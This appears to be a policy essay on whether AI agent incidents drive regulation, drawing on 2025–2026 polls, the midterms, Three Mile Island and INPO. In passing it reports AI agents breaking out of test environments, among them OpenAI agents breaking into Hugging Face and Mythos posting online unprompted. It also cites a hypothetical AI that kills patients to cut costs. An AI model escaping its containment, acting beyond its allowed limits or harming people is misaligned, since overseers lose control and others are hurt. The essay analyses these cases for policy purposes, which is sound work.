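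Several pollsters have asked whether AI is developing too fast. In a Fox News poll from January 2026, 59 percent of voters said yes (RealClearPolling, *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*). The figure was 71 percent in an Economist/YouGov poll in May (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). It was 64 percent in a late September poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The two earlier polls differ from each other by more than either differs from the September poll, so the break-in had no visible effect on answers to this question either.

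Anger about AI has grown over a longer period. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, 30 percent of adults described themselves as angry about it, up from 19 percent in late 2024. The interviews ran from July 5 to August 1, on both sides of OpenAI's admission, so the survey cannot separate the effect of the break-in from that of nearly two years of other news. Overall confidence that AI acts in the public interest stayed at 46 percent, while Democrats' confidence fell from 56 to 44 percent and Republicans' rose from 45 to 56. Majorities in both parties still wanted strict regulation.

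### What people said about rules

Pollsters found large majorities for caution on AI policy well before July. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* dates from the summer of 2025, and that December Balara's *Fox News Poll* (2025) reported that voters preferred careful development. In May, Fox News (2026) asked how urgent regulation was, and in June the AI Policy Institute gave voters a series of policy choices for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). In October, MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reported that most voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris survey wanted a government agency to regulate AI.

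| Poll | Dates | Sample | Question | Main answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | July 30–August 4, 2025 | 1,509 adults | Support or oppose a "temporary pause" on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until regulations are stronger | 67% in favour |
| Fox News, reported by Balara | December 2025 | Registered voters | Develop AI carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% carefully |
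| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February 17–March 20, 2026 | 1,330 adults | Has government done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI | 65% too little |
| Fox News | May 15–18, 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | How urgent is it for the federal government to address AI regulation | 77% extremely or very urgent |
| AI Policy Institute | June 10–11, 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety and security standards, or no regulation | 78% standards |
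| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19, 2026 | 1,320 adults | Same as in February–March | 68% too little |
| AP-NORC, reported by Labow | September 24–28, 2026 | 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too fast |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released September 30, 2026 | Adults | Require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% in favour |
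| Harvard CAPS/Harris, reported by MediaPost | Reported October 2, 2026 | Voters | Should a bipartisan government agency regulate AI | 74% yes |

Only the two Annenberg rows share a question, so Quinnipiac's 86 percent near the bottom cannot be read as a rise from the 67 percent at the top. The most similar earlier question is Gallup's from September 2025. In that poll, 80 percent wanted government rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development, according to a memo from Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that campaigns for regulation. The six-point difference means little because the pollsters and wording differ. Support was already at 80 percent, so even a frightening incident could not have raised it much.

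Question wording can change poll answers more than the incidents appear to have. The AI Policy Institute is an advocacy group, and its "standards" option mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, which few people would oppose. The group also reported that support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent across eight wordings. Fifty-seven percent of voters chose to ban a local data centre when the alternative was building it without any AI-specific rules, but only 38 percent did when the alternative was building it with safeguards.

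Even the effect of age varies between polls. The AI Policy Institute found that 73 percent of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41 percent of those under 35. But in the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more worried about the pace of AI than people over 60. In the summer Annenberg survey, the youngest adults were also the most likely to expect AI to harm the country.

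An experiment could isolate the effect of an accident better than any of these polls. Researchers would have some people read about an agent failure and others read an unrelated article, then ask both groups about regulation immediately and again months later. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reviews related research and reports that support tends to rise when people learn about specific risks, such as surveillance or discrimination in automated decisions. But a risk described in a survey is different from an accident in the news, and an effect that faded within a few weeks would do little to help a bill that takes a year to pass.

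### Agreeing with a rule and voting on it

People can support a safety rule in a poll without giving up anything else they want from government, so their answer doesn't show whether they would do so to get the rule. Pollsters use "salience" to mean how much an issue matters to people when it competes with others.

Before the break-in, AI had very little salience by the usual measure, Gallup's regular open question about the country's most important problem, which accepts more than one answer. In July 2026, 28 percent of 1,200 adults named the government or poor leadership, 12 percent immigration and 11 percent the cost of living (Gallup, 2026). Almost nobody named the advancement of computers or technology, the category closest to AI. Gallup might have counted fears of losing a job to AI under unemployment, but only 1 percent gave that answer. The interviews ended two days before OpenAI's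 admission, so they cannot show whether the break-in made AI more salient.

Two polling results from the midterms seem to conflict. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 percent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which over half of voters called data centres a major factor, though not the most important one. Both can be true if Cygnal made voters choose between issues and CBS let them rate each one separately, since a voter who voted mainly on prices could still rate data centres as a major factor.

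Mills reports that the side opposing data centre development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, in Republican and Democratic areas alike. Like a poll question, a ballot measure lets people judge one subject without ranking it against the economy. Someone choosing between two candidates for Congress can't vote separately on incident reporting.

Data centres are also easier political targets than agents because they stand in a particular place and residents can blame them for higher electricity bills. In one poll reported by RealClearPolling, 29 percent of people said higher electricity costs were their biggest concern about AI, compared with 21 percent who chose job losses. Buchanan's focus groups called data centres "soulless" buildings where nobody works. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, argued that broader anxiety about AI also shaped how people saw the buildings. Andrew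 Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard voters complain that "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control". Some of the opposition to data centres may therefore come from fears about AI itself, but most of the rise that Annenberg measured came before the public had heard of rogue agents.

Candidates noticed this anger. Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had included hard-line positions on data centres in their platforms, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). An exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters, but the poll came from Climate Power, an advocacy group, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Democrats also won the House that day, so it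 is hard to tell how much their position on data centres helped. CBS found that most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

The AI industry's political spending did not bring it a clear victory in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, a network backed by Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, had announced about $100 million in funding in 2025 and supported candidates from both parties. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) describes such groups as struggling to turn their spending into wins. They can still help the industry after an election, when few voters follow the details of a bill.

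AI rules have broad support but get little public attention, so a legislator can safely vote for them and almost as safely let them die in committee. Voters don't clearly punish either party for inaction. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23 percent preferred the Democrats and 21 percent the Republicans. Reform can still pass without much public attention, as the 1938 drug law did when most of the public did not know the bill existed. But the content of the law is then left to the people who follow it closely, including the companies it would regulate.

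### Attention while the incidents continued

Fears of AI acting by itself were common by September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, though they wanted to slow development rather than stop it. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports another poll in which about two-thirds of people saw a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Both polls appeared within a week of Amodei's essay, so some of the worry may have come from chief executives' warnings rather than from the agents. Quinnipiac found that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about autonomous agents.

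In the issue-attention cycle, early alarm comes with confidence that the problem can be fixed, but Americans were alarmed about AI and lacked that confidence. Quinnipiac's figures show that much of the alarm built up before the break-in, and RealClearPolling reports that since 2023 people have increasingly doubted the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a Minnesota truck driver who fears that AI will take his job and says, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". People who feel this way may tell a pollster that they want regulation without expecting to get it or pressing anyone for it.

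The later stages of the cycle are harder to judge after only four months. New disclosures in September and October and the outages in November gave reporters new stories before interest in the earlier ones had faded. A steady supply of incidents could hold public attention until Congress acts, but it could also make agent failures seem as ordinary as letters about stolen passwords, especially if most of them continue to do little harm.

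Answers to Quinnipiac's question about harm barely changed between March and September, though the polls would have missed a brief peak of alarm in late July. The public wanted regulation before the break-in, so it may still want it after the break-in is forgotten. The opportunity for reform is probably shorter-lived among legislators and officials, who reacted to the incidents far more than the public did.

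## Would a more harmful incident lead to more reform?

Perhaps opinion barely moved after the Hugging Face break-in because it did so little damage. If so, a more harmful incident might lead to the rules that this one did not. In July, some people thought the break-in was already serious enough to prompt action. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing company Apollo Research, told Kahn and Forlini that it should be "a wake-up call to take loss of control seriously". Connor Leahy, of the campaign group Control AI, described people in Washington as "already freaking out quite a bit". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, said the break-in might not lead to regulation by itself, but that it came only months after Mythos had alarmed American policymakers.

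### Worse incidents that few people noticed

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records, some of them about victims of domestic violence. This did far more harm than the Hugging Face break-in in July, yet *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) counts it among several incidents that policymakers and the press largely ignored. In another, Mythos got out of its test environment and posted on public web pages without being told to. Anthropic disclosed this in April, deep inside a 244-page document. The essay suggests that the Hugging Face break-in got more attention partly because it made a good story and partly because OpenAI itself said it was important.

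The comparison is imperfect because the July break-in was unusual in having both an outside victim and no human attacker. A person directed the Mexican thefts, and Mythos did not break into another company's servers. Still, the Mexican case shows that even a very large loss can draw little response.

Who gets hurt also affects whether reform follows. At a June conference reported in *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026), Simon MacDougall, a privacy and AI strategist, said "it's not always the biggest event that drives new regulation". Gill Whitehead, a visiting fellow at Oxford, pointed to society's very low tolerance for harm to children. The EU's ban on nudification apps is consistent with her point. An agent that stopped a city's buses for a morning would probably alarm more legislators than one that quietly copied another hundred million records.

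A very large disaster could even slow reform. Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026), in *Defocusing Disasters?*, model climate disasters that make prevention look more worthwhile but also destroy output and leave governments with rebuilding to pay for. These losses would hinder AI reform less, since a reporting rule costs a government very little. They could matter more for an inspectorate, which would need money and skilled staff while the same experts were repairing hospital computers.

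### What has to exist beforehand

Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks people who count on a warning shot are fooling themselves. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Elmore imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it concluded their deaths would reduce costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad software update. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has moved on. Elmore argues that a shock works only if people already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next.

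She is probably right about the confusion, but a law can pass with less public understanding than she asks for, as the 1938 drug law showed. Some of her readers replied that campaigners should keep proposals ready for when policymakers are paying attention, which is close to Kingdon's advice. *Preparing for a warning shot* calls such preparation neglected, especially for ambiguous incidents, partly because early AI safety arguments often assumed there would be no warning.

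International agreements are harder, because no legislature can bind other countries. Past crises suggest five conditions that make an agreement more likely:

- A trusted institution with technical expertise can bring governments together.
- The cause is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- Governments' interests are aligned.
- A workable remedy is ready.

| Event | Institution | Clear cause | Harm across borders | Aligned interests | Ready remedy | International result |
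|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Mostly domestic | No treaty; voluntary safety reviews |
| Ozone hole, discovered 1985 | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two conventions within five months |
| COVID-19 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | Partly | Agreement in 2025, without direct enforcement powers |

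The amount of harm an incident causes does not predict how much reform follows. COVID-19 killed millions of people and led to a weak agreement that the United States did not join. Nobody could name a victim of the ozone hole, but governments agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible, with help from the manufacturer DuPont, which had developed profitable substitutes. The 2011 Fukushima accident has the same top rating on the international scale as Chernobyl, but it led only to a non-binding action plan.

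The five conditions are still only a rough guide, because they can combine in 32 ways and four famous cases cannot show which conditions matter. "Aligned interests" is also nearly circular, since it is hard to judge without looking at whether governments agreed. For AI agents, the biggest gap is probably the lack of a suitable institution. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had Soviet and Western members when the Chernobyl reactor exploded, and it could draft the conventions itself. AI has no equivalent that both the US and Chinese governments trust.

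### Soares's argument from the pandemic

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, doubted that even a severe shock would help much. In 2021 he had urged colleagues to treat pandemic policy as practice for AI by seeking a ban on gain-of-function research, which can make germs more dangerous in order to study them. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) reported that they had achieved "approximately nothing". In his view, only a few scientists were behind this research, while AI has enormous commercial interests behind it. If governments could not restrict gain-of-function research after a pandemic, he saw little hope that they would restrict AI.

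His example is weaker than it looks because people still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory. Governments that do not accept that it did have less reason to adopt the remedy. "Nothing" also turned out to be too pessimistic, since President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in May 2025. However, the order came five years after the pandemic began, and a later president can revoke it.

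Commenters replied to Soares that governments had acted forcefully after September 11 and before the year-2000 computer bug. Another answered that AI is a harder problem than either. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as success. A lasting duty to report incidents would be real reform, but it would do little to satisfy someone who thinks governments must stop companies from building systems nobody can control.

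### The accident at Three Mile Island

The accident people most often invoke in discussions of AI is the one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. It began at about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, when pumps stopped sending water to the plant's steam generators. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes what followed. The reactor shut down automatically. Pressure rose, and the relief valve that opened to release it stuck open. The control room's instruments indicated that the valve had closed, so the operators did not know that cooling water was escaping as steam. They had no gauge for the water level around the core. Because another gauge suggested that the system held too much water, they cut back the emergency supply, and the core overheated.

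About half of the reactor core at Three Mile Island melted, but engineers only began to discover this in the 1980s. Walker (2004), in *Three Mile Island*, concludes that officials would have ordered a full evacuation if they had known. Instead, they spent a weekend worrying that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode, which it could not do without free oxygen. About 140,000 people left the area anyway. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown, had opened less than two weeks before the accident.

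The measured effect of the Three Mile Island accident on health was tiny. The two million people nearby received an average of about 1 millirem of radiation, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray. Government experts projected roughly one extra fatal cancer within fifty miles. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh studied 32,135 people who had lived within five miles and found no consistent evidence that the radiation had affected death rates. A North Carolina team had disputed the consensus in 1997, linking the accident to leukaemia and lung cancer, but it used the same data in which a Columbia University group had found no convincing link.

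President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician who ran Dartmouth College. Seven months after the accident, it blamed a "mindset" of focusing on equipment and neglecting the people who operated it. It also found that a similar sequence had begun in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where an operator closed a backup valve in time. Neither the reactor's manufacturer nor the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had effectively warned other plants. Similarly, OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet in May 2026, but testing continued.

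The White House supported 38 of Kemeny's 44 recommendations. The NRC temporarily stopped issuing licences, set up a 24-hour operations centre and required plants to report significant events immediately. It also tightened operator training and expanded a programme that now keeps at least two inspectors at each plant. Most of these changes needed no new regulator, because Congress had already created the NRC in the mid-1970s. Three Mile Island is a clear case of durable reform after an accident with almost no measurable victims.

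The nuclear industry also shrank, but its decline began before the accident. American utilities ordered 44 reactors in 1973 and only 11 from 1975 to 1978. By late 1975 they had postponed 122 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors because borrowing was expensive and electricity demand was growing more slowly. The accident deepened the slump, and the new safety rules raised costs. By early 1985 utilities had cancelled 28 more plants, some of them nearly finished. AI companies are growing quickly, so a comparable accident would probably shrink their business less. They would also have more money to resist new rules.

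### Why the utilities policed one another

Two weeks after the accident, the heads of the nuclear utilities formed a committee to coordinate their response. Kemeny's commission recommended that the industry write its own standards of excellence. Within nine months of the accident, the industry had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to NEI's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. INPO began work in January 1980 with $11 million a year from the utilities. It inspects plants, rates them against its standards and pressures the executives whose plants do badly, an approach that a scholar quoted by Walker called "management by embarrassment".

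Financial incentives reinforced the effect of embarrassment. Under a 1975 change to federal law, every reactor owner has to contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers. A mutual insurer that the utilities founded in 1980 has required its members to join INPO and has used INPO's ratings to set premiums. Executives also hoped that good behaviour would keep the NRC from managing their plants.

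In 1987 investigators discovered that operators at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were routinely sleeping on duty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant for two years, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, successfully pressed the company's board to replace its chief executive. INPO's part was impressive, but its effect is hard to separate from the government's because the NRC had already closed the plant. American reactors also ran at about 70 percent of capacity in the 1980s, up from 50 to 60 percent in the 1970s, and had fewer emergency shutdowns, but INPO and stricter NRC rules arrived together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. INPO still inspects American plants, so the reform has lasted.

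### Do AI developers depend on one another?

An incident at one AI company has some political effect on its competitors. The FRONTIER Act would bind OpenAI's competitors as well as OpenAI, and the July break-in prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found three similar incidents.

AI developers are in almost the reverse commercial position to American utilities in 1979. Those utilities mostly served separate territories, so a household that distrusted one could not switch to another, and they could share operating data without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same businesses, and one company's failure can send buyers to its rivals, as Waymo gained when Cruise lost its permits. Anthropic's removal of evidence from METR's assessment shows how reluctant a developer is to let competitors learn from its work. No law makes one developer pay for damage that another's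 agent causes.

Congress could give frontier AI developers a reason to inspect one another by copying the nuclear insurance rule and requiring each of them to contribute to losses above the responsible company's insurance cover. Careful companies would resent paying for careless ones, and foreign developers whose models anyone can download might never join. But without some shared cost of this kind, an industry body modeled on INPO would be much weaker than INPO. It would also need the backing of a regulator with the power to stop an agent.

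### Alarm as advertising, and laws made in haste

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, thinks that alarm over an AI incident can help AI companies. She borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for warnings that accept an industry's grandest claims and so advertise its products. In her view, OpenAI's July announcement presented a badly built test environment as proof of how capable its models were, though she does not suggest that OpenAI staged the break-in. She worries that people who fear an unstoppable machine will ask for a kill switch, when the incident showed that a company had disabled its own safeguards. She would prefer mandatory incident reports, audits of test environments, liability for harm to others and security standards for internal testing.

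Her reading of the July announcement is fair, but OpenAI's August account, published after her article, is hard to read as advertising because it admitted that staff had missed warning signs. Operators also need a way to stop an agent, whether it escaped through its own ability or someone's carelessness. Congress doesn't have to choose between her remedies and a shutdown power, since the FRONTIER Act has elements of both.

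Klonick also warns that a poor rule is hard to remove, like the one that filled websites with cookie notices. In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, Romano (2014) draws on financial regulation to argue that legislators in a crisis feel they must act before anyone understands the cause, so they adopt existing proposals, often written for another problem. Then they leave the law alone. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals, and took eight years to exempt even the smallest companies from one costly audit requirement. The Dodd-Frank Act called for 400 new rules, and regulators had missed 104 deadlines by its first anniversary.

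*The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) rejects her starting point, arguing that a wide range of events leads to financial laws and that crises are a less typical cause than she supposes. Coffee has the opposite fear, that reforms wear away too easily. Reforms can last or wear away, since the costly audit rule stayed while Congress loosened the bank stress tests.

Romano's complaint is also a problem for anyone who follows Kingdon's advice, because she distrusts the ready-made proposals that let reform pass. An old proposal can be good or bad. Legislators can ask whether it would have prevented the failure they are responding to, or at least revealed it sooner.

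A ban on open models would fail that test for the July break-in, since OpenAI's agents ran on closed models and Hugging Face needed an open one to investigate. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University, told Kahn and Forlini that American policy should support open models good enough to replace the Chinese model Hugging Face used. A different accident could justify restricting open models, because nobody can take back a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

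Romano proposes giving crisis laws an expiry date, letting regulators grant exemptions and encouraging small experiments. An expiry date can help if someone measures the law's results, as the exchanges did during the pilot of the share price limits. Without that evidence, the main effect is that opponents know how long they have to wait for the law to lapse.

### Whether repeated incidents add up

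Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument assumes that incidents accumulate, but *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. It used Google Trends to measure public interest in 18 hurricanes over a one-year period: six before the COVID-19 pandemic, six during it and six after. Interest was significantly lower during the pandemic and had not recovered afterwards. It argues that a flood of information and misinformation, along with political polarisation, has weakened the effect of both disasters and the stories people tell about them.

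Six storms per period is a small sample, and hurricanes differ greatly in strength and in how many people they threaten. Also, Google Trends measures a term's share of searches, so interest in a storm can appear to fall when people search more for other things. More importantly, the study concerns a crowded news environment rather than repeated failures of one kind. The ignored letters about data breaches are a closer comparison.

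Earlier incidents can also increase coverage of a new one. UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?* describes research on bursts of very heavy coverage that last at least a week. Such a burst needs a dramatic event and space in the news, and similar recent stories can contribute to it. So an agent that disrupted a hospital after a year of smaller failures might get more coverage than it would have without them, while another mistaken visa form would probably get less.

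Officials may keep track of incidents even when the public does not. On August 3, according to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked Sam Altman for a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its records. Later disclosures gave senators more examples for their September hearing. But officials can track only the incidents they hear about, and OpenAI chose not to disclose its agents' edits to the German coding wiki.
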